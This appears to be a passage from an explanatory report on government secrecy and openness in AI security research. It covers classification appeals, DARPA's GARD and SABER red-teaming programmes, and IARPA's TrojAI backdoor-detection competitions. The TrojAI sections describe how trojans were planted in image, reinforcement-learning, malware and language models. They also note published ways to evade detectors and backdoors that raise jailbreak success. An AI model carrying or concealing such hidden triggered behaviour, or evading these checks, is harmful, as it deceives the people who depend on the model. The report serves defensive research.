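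The company has few ways to appeal. Nobody has classified anything, so the appeals system for classified information doesn't apply. The company can revise the paper, take the matter to a more senior official, or challenge a CUI marking. But even a successful challenge to the marking wouldn't release the paper, because the disclosure clause covers all unclassified information about the contract. The company's best opportunity is before it signs the contract, when it can ask the contracting officer for a written determination that part of the work is fundamental research.

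Executive Order 14438, which President Trump signed on 20 November 2026, also restricts what contractors tell Congress. They must notify the White House and the contracting agency before answering a congressional request about their government work, and must follow instructions to withhold communications that the government considers privileged. The order does not expressly apply to grants, according to Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Executive Order 14438 Creates New Notice And Coordination Requirements For Congressional Requests* (2026). The National Law Review's *A Highwire Act* reports that commentators expect lawsuits, and that it is unclear what counts as a request or what happens to a company that doesn't comply.

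The fourth setting is a programme that works at the Secret level. An official with original authority has usually made the decision before the test begins, and the guide records it. The researcher who writes up the test looks up "effect of patches on hit rate" in the guide, finds "Secret", and marks the result Secret. A form attached to the contract, DD 254, sets out the security requirements. For example, the Air Force edition of the Defense Department's security manual applies to contractors' support staff when the contract or this form requires it.

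The hit rate then stays out of any public paper. The researcher might repeat the experiment on a public detector and submit that version for review. Reviewers could still object, because readers might infer from the choice of patch what worked on the secret system. Someone who publishes without approval can lose access to classified information and the job that depends on it, and may face prosecution if the text contains secrets.

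The researcher whose report is classified Secret has stronger formal rights to challenge the restriction than the contractor whose report is unclassified. Under the 2009 order, authorised holders are "encouraged and expected" to challenge classifications they believe are improper. An agency must offer review by an impartial official or panel and may not retaliate. If it rejects the challenge, the holder can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which has members from several departments.

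However, Obama's order excludes documents that people must submit for pre-publication review under a nondisclosure agreement. The researcher can therefore use this procedure to challenge the classification of the test report, but not the agency's refusal to clear a manuscript based on that report. The researcher can challenge that refusal only through the agency's own appeal process or in court. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), a federal appeals court held that judges may check whether the CIA had properly classified the passages it cut from a former officer's article, but should defer to the agency's reasoned judgement about the harm from disclosure.

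Authorised holders of classified information rarely bring challenges to the appeals panel. In the 2024 fiscal year it decided one such challenge, from a holder at the National Security Agency. The panel upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were secret. The panel's figures don't include challenges that agencies settled internally.

Requests for declassification reach the panel more often. In the same year, it decided 14 such appeals, which involved 33 documents. It released 20 documents in full and 6 in part, overruling the agencies at least partly on 26 of the 33. The panel might be much less willing to release documents about a recent weapons test, because the people who appealed had chosen their cases, and the oversight office's examples concern Laos in 1961 and the 1991 Gulf War. The panel decided or closed 58 appeals that year, and about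 1,200 were waiting. At that pace, an appeal at the back of the queue would wait about 20 years for a decision.

### Criticism of over-classification, and the case for secrecy

People inside the government, as well as outside it, complain that it classifies too much. According to the Knight Institute's article, a bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan found a deep-rooted "culture of secrecy" almost three decades ago and recommended that Congress set the rules by law. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* records, but presidents still set most of the rules by executive order. In his letter to the president, the director of the oversight office called over-classification a longstanding, systemic problem that erodes public trust and puts national security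 at risk.

Pentagon leaders partly agree. In a memo of 5 October 2026, quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications" and trap data, which slows innovation. In an August notice, the Air Force blamed old software for high error rates and frequent over-classification. Both documents promote new tools, so Feinberg and the Air Force had a reason to stress the faults of the old ones.

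The amount of wrongly classified information is harder to estimate. The oversight office found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents it inspected in the 2024 fiscal year, but this figure is not a rate of over-classification. The most frequent error was a missing list of sources, and a document with a faulty label can still contain information that should be secret.

The incentives probably favour secrecy, even though the order provides for sanctions against people who knowingly, wilfully or negligently classify information wrongly, as well as against people who disclose secrets. A leaked weakness may have an obvious victim, but few people ever learn about a harmless result that an engineer marked Secret. The Knight Institute's article proposes financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify, and rewards for staff who successfully challenge classification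 decisions.

The 2009 order says the government keeps information secret to protect citizens, institutions, homeland security and relations with other countries. In June 2026, the White House ordered classified tests of language models' hacking abilities. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts a more specific reason for secrecy in this case, which is that it stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. She still criticises the tests because the public and many security professionals will not learn the results.

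That reason applies strongly to the patch. An enemy who paints a pattern on a truck usually can't tell whether a drone overlooked the truck or its operators chose not to attack. A published hit rate would give the enemy that feedback, much as Proofpoint's leaked scores did for Landers and Pearce. The enemy could print the pattern within a day, while the army might need months to retrain and test its detector. The case for secrecy is weaker if the pattern and its effect are already public, or if secrecy also keeps other teams that use the same detector from learning about the flaw. The history of cryptography can help to show how often a secret flaw stays unknown to an opponent.

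The Pentagon's current remedy includes an AI-aided classification system. Feinberg's memo calls for a limited version within 180 days, and Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported a rollout on 24 November. If the pilot succeeds, the system is to become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. It could help engineers apply the guides consistently, but it would not correct a guide that classifies too much. DARPA's open and secret programmes show how much depends on what the guides classify.

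## Two government programmes that published their results: GARD and TrojAI

Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) was a DARPA programme to develop defences against attacks such as evasion. Most defences at the time worked against only one attack, and researchers often tested them with measures that had little to do with security. DARPA's web page *GARD* gives the programme's aims as a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and tests based on realistic scenarios.

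Much of what GARD published is tools for testing defences. Armory is a software platform for running repeatable evaluations of defences, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library for attacking and defending models. GARD's researchers, from IBM, Google, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Two Six Technologies, also released APRICOT, a dataset for checking how well printed patches fool object detectors in the real world. Google contributed a set of "test dummies", practice defences that each represent a common idea. Such tools make it harder to overrate a defence by testing it only with weak attacks.

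In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that deals with information technology, said that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 fiscal year and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. Turek said that DARPA released open-source tools to "raise defenses broadly", and that the AI office could adapt them to military needs. DARPA can therefore publish a method without revealing how well it works on any weapon.

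Turek also said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses", but neither he nor DARPA's page gives figures. A second programme, TrojAI, published far more detailed results.

### TrojAI and its hidden test models

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started the work in 2020. Organisations often get models from suppliers or public websites and can't check how they were trained. IARPA therefore wanted software that examines a finished model and estimates the probability that it contains a trojan, which is hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but that an adversary has trained to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

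The chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the research teams. NIST ran the tests with three other laboratories. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how the work went.

The testers needed to know which models had trojans in order to score a detector, so they trained their own. They made 19,264 models, about half with trojans, for more than two dozen competition rounds. In a typical round, NIST published some of the models so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the rest for testing. Each team uploaded its detector as a self-contained program. NIST ran the program on a machine without a network connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams from outside the programme could also enter.

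NIST kept the test models hidden because researchers could otherwise have examined them by hand, and IARPA wanted a tool that works by itself. A team could still learn something about the hidden models by submitting many versions of its detector and keeping the changes that raised its score, so NIST checked for this with a second hidden set. In the image round of February 2021, some detectors did much better on the published models than on the hidden ones, a sign that they had partly memorised the published models. Their scores on the two hidden sets were similar, so repeated submission doesn't seem to have distorted the results.

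Withholding test models is different from classifying results. NIST withheld the models to make the scores meaningful, then published the scores and explained how it had built the models. A classified programme may give researchers full access to the system they are testing without ever publishing the results.

At first NIST ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector assigned to the right answer. Lower scores are better. A detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half of that. Suppose a detector is right about 90 of 100 models. If it assigns 99% probability to every verdict, it scores 0.47 and misses the target. If it assigns 90% to the same verdicts, it scores 0.33 and meets the target.

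Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their confidence in this way, and the programme eventually switched to a measure called ROC-AUC. This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. All the detection scores below are ROC-AUC values.

### From road signs to language models

The first rounds used image classifiers. The testers pasted a traffic sign onto a street photograph, added a coloured polygon as the trigger, and changed the label. Later they made the triggers more selective. A polygon might work only on one type of sign, only at the bottom left of the sign, or only if it was red. They also put the polygon on other signs and left those labels correct, so that the network wouldn't react to the polygon alone. Other triggers were colour filters over the whole picture,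 like those on Instagram. In the object-detection rounds, a trigger could make one object disappear. In one picture, the model missed the zebra with the patch but found all the others.

Other rounds used reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In LavaWorld, the agent crosses a grid to reach a green square while avoiding lava. The testers rewarded it for entering the lava whenever the trigger was present. The first trigger altered the numbers the agent received as its view of the grid, a change a real adversary could seldom make. The next was a cross of five lava squares, a pattern that could also occur by chance. In a more realistic simulation, a wheeled agent headed for an obstacle if other moving objects flanked or followed it in a particular formation. An adversary might be able to arrange that without touching the agent's software.

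The cybersecurity rounds were closest to the malware scanner described earlier. One set of small networks classified PDF files as harmless or malicious from 135 features, such as the number of pages. The testers worked out which features mattered most to a clean model and chose three to 30 of them as the trigger. They set these features to particular values in some of the harmless training files without changing the labels. The model learned to associate those values with harmless files, so a malware author who knew them could use them to make a malicious file pass as harmless. The testers kept a changed example only if its features could belong to a valid PDF.

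They set similar limits in other cyber rounds. For Android apps, they changed only the permissions and hardware that an app requests. For network traffic, the model took the first 784 bytes of a connection as a 28-by-28-pixel image. They allowed the trigger only in the part of a packet that carries content, because changing the rest might have made the packet invalid. These limits matter because researchers would learn little about security from a trigger that no real file or packet could contain.

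The language rounds began with models for narrow tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. After Meta released its LLaMA models in 2023, the testers could also plant trojans in large language models. Their first attempts were easy to spot because they had trained the trigger phrases into the models so thoroughly that a model given only "mercury" would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of the trigger. In a later version, the trigger made the model answer the question correctly and then add an advertisement for an invented product. The model wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so there was no fixed text to search for.

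### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis searches a model's parameters for traces of a trojan without giving the model any input. A team starts with models known to be clean or trojaned and calculates figures for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight. It then trains a small, ordinary discriminative classifier on these figures to tell the two groups apart, and applies it to the suspect model. An attacker could try to evade this detector by adjusting the trojaned model's weights.

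Researchers at the University of California, San Diego found one such trace in image classifiers. The last layer of the network has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger works on every image, the target class has to accept a much wider range of features than the others, so its weights tend to have an unusually large sum. Suppose that nine of ten rows have sums between 4.6 and 5.4, and the tenth has a sum of 9.4. Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the whole range:

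Q = (9.4 − 5.4) / (9.4 − 4.6) ≈ 0.83

For ten values, a Q above about 0.47 is unusual enough to arouse suspicion.

Comparing weights across different models is harder. A developer can reorder the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, without changing the network's answers, so the weight in a given position may serve unrelated functions in two networks. One team therefore sorted the weights by size before comparing them. On models from a separate 2022 competition that had started from random weights, sorting raised the score from 0.54 to 0.87 for one group of digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a group of road-sign classifiers. Sorting lowered the score, in one case from 1.0 to 0.80, when all the networks had started from the same published model, because their neurons were already in matching positions.

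Weight analysis is quick. One team needed about ten minutes for all the PDF models in a round. But the method needs plenty of example models, and it tends to get less accurate as the suspect model gets larger, because an attacker can spread a trojan over many small changes.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the wrong answer to the trigger. In an early version called Neural Cleanse, the defender picks a class t and asks how small a patch would push any image into it. The patch consists of a pattern p and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered version of an image x is

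(1 − m)·x + m·p

Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. Starting from a few clean images, the defender follows the gradient to find the m and p that minimise

average error for class t + λ × (sum of m)

The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to class t. The second penalises large masks, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The defender repeats the search for every class. It usually takes a large patch to make a clean model classify any image as, say, a stop sign, but a small patch is enough if someone has planted a trojan with a small trigger.

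The defender then has to decide which masks are abnormally small. Suppose that a model has ten classes, and the masks have sizes 96, 104, 99, 101, 93, 107, 98, 102, 100 and 12. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The median size is 99.5.
2. The distances from the median are 3.5, 4.5, 0.5, 1.5, 6.5, 7.5, 1.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 87.5, and their median is 3.
3. Multiplying by 1.48 makes this figure comparable to a standard deviation, which gives about 4.4.
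4. The last mask is 87.5 / 4.4, or almost 20 such units, below the median. The next most unusual mask, 107, is only 1.7 units away.

With a cut-off of two units, the defender flags only the last class. The ordinary average and standard deviation would have worked much less well, because the tiny mask itself lowers the average and increases the standard deviation. By that measure, the mask lies only about three standard deviations from the average, which is the furthest any value in a set of ten numbers can lie.

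The basic method looks for a patch that works on images of every class, so it can miss a trigger that works only on one type of sign. The defender can search separately for each pair of original and target class, but a model with 100 classes has 9,900 such pairs. K-Arm, a method developed by a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, reduces the work by running each search briefly, then spending most of its time on those where the mask is small or shrinking fast. It also chooses some searches at random so that it doesn't abandon the right class too early. K-Arm took 62% to 99% less time than two older methods that searched every class. For object detectors, the older methods took an average of 50 hours per model, when NIST allowed ten minutes. The same team developed a version that finished within a few minutes.

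As mentioned earlier, words can't be adjusted gradually. The Purdue team got round this by representing the unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of all the words and word pieces in the vocabulary (30,522 in one common model), whose weights the computer can adjust gradually. As the search goes on, the computer forces the mixture towards a single word.

For large language models, the team searched for the hidden reply instead of the trigger. If someone has trained a model to give one fixed reply, each word of it makes the next almost certain. The team's BAIT method adds each possible first word to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues in the same way with unusual confidence. On 125 models, most of which the team had made, BAIT scored 0.98 on average, while adapted versions of older methods scored 0.61. BAIT would presumably be much worse at detecting a hidden reply that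 the model words differently each time, such as an advertisement.

### Trojans that nobody planted

Trigger inversion sometimes finds a small, effective trigger in a clean model. A network may learn a shortcut from its training data, for example that cows always stand on grass, and the right patch can exploit it. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. They resemble the weaknesses behind adversarial patches, and the testers tried to distinguish them from planted trojans by training their models to resist adversarial examples. False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme.

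The Purdue team's Ex-Ray method is designed to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a face-recognition model is trained to recognise Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. If a patch makes the model label pictures of Alex as Brian by affecting the features that represent the nose, the trigger is probably natural, because it uses a real difference between the two. If the patch works through unrelated features, someone probably planted the trigger. Ex-Ray finds the real differences by swapping internal values between pictures of the two people until the model misidentifies them. Adding this check improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

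A trigger's success rate is not enough to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. In the object-detection rounds, natural patches could succeed more than half the time, while the triggers the team reconstructed from real trojans often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time. An attacker could exploit this overlap by planting a trojan that fires less reliably. Such a trojan can still be useful to the attacker. In one benchmark of language models, even backdoors with low success rates made jailbreaks considerably more successful.

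The distinction between natural and deliberately inserted trojans may matter less to a model's owner than to the competition. A detector loses points for flagging a natural trojan because nobody tampered with the model, but an attacker who discovers the same weakness can use it without having had access to the training data, so the owner would probably want to know about it. Reese and colleagues likewise suggest that some of the methods can help developers find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

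### How well the detectors worked

The table gives the best scores that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in selected rounds. A dash means that they list none.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | – | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
| Three text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
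| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| LavaWorld, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Different teams ran these methods, so small differences mean little. The second column is a loose category. It includes SRI's detector for LavaWorld, which checks whether small changes in what the agent sees affect its decisions in the normal way, rather than reconstructing a trigger. A trojaned agent shows too little aversion to lava.

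Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially for the larger models in the later rounds. The table gives this some support, but neither approach did well on network traffic.

The perfect score for language models is less impressive than it looks, because that round had only 12 test models and the trojans in them produced fixed phrases. The report's own summary calls large language models a "security crisis" and says that their range of possible inputs makes traditional detection methods obsolete. It mentions triggers such as an abstract concept or the course of a conversation, which are much harder to search for than a phrase.

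Another weakness is that a detector can do very well by learning the peculiarities of one collection of models. In the two object-detection rounds, one team's weight analysis scored 0.96 in August 2022 but 0.52, close to random guessing, in February 2023. The models in the first round came from a single dataset and had only two designs, while those in the second were more varied.

NIST tested this by running the detectors from three image rounds on the other rounds' models. Several that had done well in their own round did poorly in the others. One group, which included the Purdue researchers, improved with practice. Some of its detectors from the last of the three rounds also did well on the first and passably on the second. Moving from images to text or another type of data took significant new work each time, even when a team kept the same general idea.

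The testers also studied what makes a trojan hard to find. For the image round of February 2021, they trained a decision tree to imitate each of 14 good detectors, then used the trees to estimate how much each property of a model affected detection. The network's design shifted accuracy by about 0.5%, while the share of training pictures containing the trigger shifted it by about 8%.

The direction of that second effect is unclear because the report contradicts itself. According to the analysis, trojans get harder to detect as more of the training pictures contain the trigger, but the report's conclusion lists a low share of such pictures among the things that made detection difficult. The testers had about 300 models to represent some 900 million possible combinations of properties, and they warn that their coverage was sparse.

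### Removing a trojan

A large model can be too expensive to throw away, so in 2022 IARPA extended the programme to include removing trojans. NIST scored the attempts with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the trojan's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

If a trojan worked 90% of the time before the repair and 9% afterwards, the repair removed 0.9 of its success. If normal accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, the model kept 0.95 of it. Fidelity is then 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The second factor is necessary because a defender could remove any trojan by wiping the model.

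SRI achieved the best result for image classifiers, at least 0.94. It used a second network that compares the model's internal values on a new picture with those on 300 reference pictures, and corrects the new values if they look suspicious. This suppresses the trojan while the model runs but leaves it in the weights. Deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52.

Removal went much worse for large language models. In one version of the leaderboard, the best entry scored 0.52 and NIST's own sample program scored 0.45. Even these scores overstate how well the programs removed trojans. A clean model has no trojan to remove, so the first factor counts as 1, and a program that changes nothing gets full marks for that model. If half of the models are clean, such a program scores 0.5.

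Knowing the trigger helps defenders remove a trojan. The Purdue team used reconstructed triggers to repair smaller language models, and the trojans' success rate fell from 98.7% to 5.8%. But a defender who doesn't know the true trigger can't test whether the repair has worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is an unsolved problem and that a repaired model may still contain part of the trojan. They recommend several layers of protection, including checking where data and models come from, filtering inputs, and having a red team test models before an organisation relies on them.

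### What openness brought

Researchers who want to study trojans can download thousands of models already labelled as clean or trojaned, which would be expensive to train again. Several of the TrojAI teams also published their code. The published results include failures, which a vendor would have little reason to advertise, so a buyer can see that a detector that scores 0.96 in one round might be useless in the next.

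Although TrojAI was open to outsiders, it attracted fewer of them than IARPA had wanted. Reese and colleagues write that they "had hoped to engage with the research community more than was achieved", although researchers around the world did use the data. They don't explain why, but the entry procedure may have contributed. Competitors had to turn experimental code into a program that ran without supervision, and they could wait a long time to find out why it had crashed.

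Attackers can read the results as well. Anyone who plants a trojan in a model can run the published detectors on it before uploading it, and change it until the detectors find nothing. One of the programme's teams published a method, GRASP, for making trojans that escape gradient-based trigger inversion. The team used GRASP to explain why inversion works and how to improve it, but the paper could also help a saboteur. The risk seems modest so far, because the programme has found no hidden triggers in use outside the laboratory. When researchers ran TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems.

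Real trojans are rare, so a detector that scores well in the competition could still raise mostly false alarms in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In the competition, where about half of the models had trojans, about 90% of its alarms would be correct. If an agency scanned 10,000 models, of which ten had trojans, the detector would catch nine of them and also flag 999 clean models, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. Without a second, more precise check, the agency would discard many good models.

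The competition scores all come from models that the testers built or altered themselves. Readers can't learn from them which models intelligence agencies use, whether anyone has scanned those models, or what a scan found. This probably made the results easier to publish, since they exposed no weakness in a system an agency relied on.

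## A programme run under Secret classification: SABER

DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme pays teams to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones. These targets are much closer to real use than TrojAI's test models, since DARPA describes them as systems the US military could deploy within one to three years. Much of the work is classified Secret, and contractors need DARPA's permission to publish any of it.

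The programme's design is public, however. In March 2025 DARPA issued a call for proposals, briefing slides and answers to about 100 questions from bidders. It updated the call on 7 and 23 April, so some of the original terms may have changed.

### Why SABER leaves out language models

DARPA says in the solicitation that it focuses on discriminative models because near-term military systems will use them widely. When one bidder asked whether language models or other foundation models were in scope, DARPA answered no in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). DARPA told another bidder to assume that the drone carries a graphics processor running a "small" discriminative model. It did say that experience attacking language models might be of some use.

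Nathaniel Bastian, the army lieutenant colonel who manages the programme, gave a further reason in SIGNAL Media's interview *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. He said companies were already red-teaming language models but were "not focused on classic machine learning" or on how battlefield systems use it. This fits the shift in research that Rando and colleagues describe.

The choice also makes the results easier to score, because a vehicle either slows down or it doesn't, and nobody has to judge whether an answer was harmful. But the Pentagon will learn little from the programme about military systems that contain language models. If soldiers began to direct vehicles through a language model, for example, an enemy might try prompt injection, which SABER doesn't test.

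### What laboratory attacks leave out

DARPA accepts that researchers have found many ways to make models fail, but argues that most experiments gave the attacker unrealistic access. Researchers commonly assume that the attacker has the model's weights and can set its input directly. An enemy would have to obtain the weights and then find a way to put the altered input in front of a sensor.

Many experiments also use single images, which the attacker controls completely, whereas a drone films a changing scene while it moves. DARPA therefore treats published success rates as an upper bound and considers it an open question how close field attacks would come to them.

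DARPA illustrated the problem in its slides with the stop-sign study by Eykholt and colleagues. The example suits the argument well because those researchers had white-box access and cropped their photographs by hand.

Some invented numbers show how much the extra steps could matter. Suppose that a patch fools a detector 90% of the time in the laboratory. The enemy has a 40% chance of learning enough about the detector to design the patch, and the patch has a 50% chance of surviving the weather, the distance and the camera. The overall chance of success is then

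0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 18%

But an enemy can try more than one route. If three independent attacks each have an 18% chance, at least one of them succeeds with probability

1 − 0.82³ ≈ 45%

With 12 such attacks, the chance would be about 91%, slightly higher than the original laboratory rate. Real attacks would rarely be independent, since one stolen model could help with several of them. Still, the laboratory rate is an upper bound only for a single attack, and an enemy who can choose among many could exceed it. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said that researchers had not fully explored how an adversary could combine methods "to cause real harm on the battlefield".

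In tests, published attacks worked much less often on production cars than on academic models, which supports DARPA's argument. The Cylance case is a reason for caution, because outsiders got full access to a model its maker had tried to hide. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone might manage something similar.

DARPA has allowed for this by planning to test white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. It doesn't define "hidden-box", which presumably means that the attacker can't even see the model's outputs.

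The solicitation also mentions that the published attacks may make the Defense Department less willing to adopt AI. Realistic tests could show that some of this worry is unnecessary, and they could also reveal real dangers.

### Three technical teams

The outside researchers form Technical Team 1. Several groups develop attack techniques, and one contractor combines these into a toolkit that others can use. Technical Team 2 supplies vehicles and drones from existing DARPA and other government projects. Technical Team 3 is a government team, possibly with staff from national laboratories and university-affiliated research centres. It plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures their effects.

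The researchers and the government team together make up the red team. The people who supply the target systems are the blue team, the usual name for defenders. The government team therefore takes part in the attacks whose success it measures. Outside reviewers could check for bias if they had the data, but only people with security clearances are likely to see it.

DARPA groups the attack techniques into four broad kinds:

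- physical methods, which change the scene in front of the sensors
- adversarial AI, which calculates inputs that make a model err
- cyber methods, which get into the computers that store data or run models
- electronic warfare, which interferes with sensors through the electromagnetic spectrum

Whatever the method, the attack has to work through the AI. The red team may alter what the vehicle perceives so that it steers badly, but may not take over the steering directly. That would be ordinary hacking, which the Pentagon already has tests for.

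Within this limit, SABER's scope is wide. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that an AI-enabled system has "more areas of vulnerability than just the model", and listed the environment, the sensors, the data links and the process of developing the model. SABER therefore covers much of what Vassilev and colleagues leave to traditional cybersecurity. It does not cover attacks aimed directly at the parts that act on the AI's output, so a vehicle that does well in SABER could still be easy to stop by other means.

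### Ground vehicles, then drones

In the first exercise, an autonomous ground vehicle drives across rough terrain to a goal, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. DARPA expects the vehicle to have ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The second exercise uses drones with rotors, and the red team tries to reduce the share of missions, such as reconnaissance or a strike, that the drones complete. The drones will probably have only ordinary and thermal cameras.

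DARPA chose two different systems so that methods that work on both should also apply to new ones. The ground vehicle, for instance, follows fairly predictable paths, while a drone can approach from any direction. But two systems are a small sample, and TrojAI's detectors often did badly on unfamiliar models.

Several sensors may protect the ground vehicle, since its lidar can detect an obstacle that its camera misses. When a bidder asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough, DARPA replied that the red team would have to consider effects on several. It also said it would test poisoned training data and experiment with how easy the attacks are to notice. A person supervises the target system, and the red team's score depends partly on whether the attack leads that person to make worse decisions.

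Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, which sets a baseline, and adds the researchers' new tools in the other three. It receives general information about the target in advance, but no passwords or model weights. DARPA intends to vary the amount of this information to find out how much it helps.

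DARPA has not named the vehicle. One bidder assumed it would come from RACER, DARPA's programme for driving off-road without GPS or a planned route, and DARPA neither confirmed nor corrected this in its answer.

RACER gets much more publicity than SABER. According to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), soldiers used RACER vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in an exercise in November 2025. The programme manager said that engineers could retrain the software for new terrain in a day instead of the usual weeks. Retraining this quickly may leave less time to check the new data for poisoning.

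Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that four RACER vehicles searched for simulated enemies at Fort Knox in October 2026. The vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, but a person had to approve any shot. Testers considered them ready for use. If SABER is testing similar vehicles, the public can read about what they do well but probably not how they fail.

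### How DARPA scores the red team

DARPA combines the damage, speed and cost of an attack in one number, the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric:

R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the share of the system's normal performance that remains under attack. T is the time the red team needs to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is the cost, including computing power. DARPA scales T and C to lie between 0 and 1, and will decide how after the baseline experiment. The three θs are weights that add up to one. R rises when an attack does more damage, takes less time or costs less.

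DARPA has not published the weights and may change them between the exercises. Suppose that they are 0.6 for performance and 0.2 each for time and cost. In the baseline experiment, an attack slows a vehicle from 20 km/h to 16 km/h, so P = 0.8, and T and C are both 0.5. Then

R = 1 / (0.48 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 1 / 0.68 ≈ 1.47

DARPA expects R to exceed the baseline by 10%, 20% and 40% in the later experiments. If time and cost stay the same, the red team has to slow the vehicle by this much:

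| Month of the exercise | Increase in R | R | P | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 1.47 | 0.80 | 16.0 km/h |
| 3 | 10% | 1.62 | 0.70 | 13.9 km/h |
| 6 | 20% | 1.76 | 0.61 | 12.2 km/h |
| 9 | 40% | 2.06 | 0.48 | 9.5 km/h |

The red team could also reach the final target by reducing P to 0.6 and cutting time and cost to about 0.31 each. DARPA's slides label the 10% and 40% increases as goals and the 20% increase as the metric, so DARPA may judge the programme mainly by the 20% figure.

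The weights make a large difference. If performance had a weight of only 0.2, and time and cost had weights of 0.4 each, the baseline would be 1 / 0.56, or about 1.79. A 40% increase would require the denominator to fall to 0.4. Time and cost already add up to 0.4, so the red team would have to bring the vehicle to a complete halt.

Taken literally, the formula can also give a good score to an attack that does nothing. With the original weights, a free, instant attack with no effect has P = 1 and T = C = 0. It scores 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, which is better than the attack that slowed the vehicle to 16 km/h. DARPA may have a way to exclude such cases, because the slides show a sketch of a "feasible region", but they don't define its limits.

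The slides define P less clearly than the solicitation does. For drones, they divide the rate of failed missions under attack by the normal rate of successful ones. If attacks cut the success rate from 80% to 40%, P would be 40/80, or 0.5, under the solicitation's definition, but 60/80, or 0.75, under the slides'. If attacks cut the success rate to 20%, P would fall to 0.25 under the solicitation's definition but rise to 1 under the slides'. The solicitation's definition is presumably right, since the slides' would penalise the red team for succeeding.

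DARPA also calls 1/R a proxy for operational security risk. This value falls as the attacks improve, from 0.68 to 0.49 in the example, so a lower one means the system is at greater risk.

The percentage targets measure how much the red team has improved, not how secure the vehicle is. A 40% increase could still leave the vehicle driving well if existing tools barely affected it in the first experiment. If those tools had already stopped it, the researchers would have less room for improvement, although the vehicle would be much more vulnerable. DARPA could therefore announce that it had met the target without revealing how badly the attacks affected the vehicle.

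### Contracts and the likely timetable

On 1 February 2026, DARPA awarded $3,888,370 to BAE Systems and $4,699,075 to Lockheed Martin. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract. Kitware leads work on physical attacks, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner. The three contracts total about $12.6 million. There may be others, because Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that more awards might follow.

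Competition for the money was strong. HigherGov's *HR001126CE030*, a record of the BAE contract, lists 51 bids. The contract runs until 31 January 2028, which matches the 24 months in the solicitation. DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, so the programme apparently began about three months late. If February 2026 was the first month, the published plan gives these dates:

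| Programme months | Dates | Work | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | February–May 2026 | Preparation | None |
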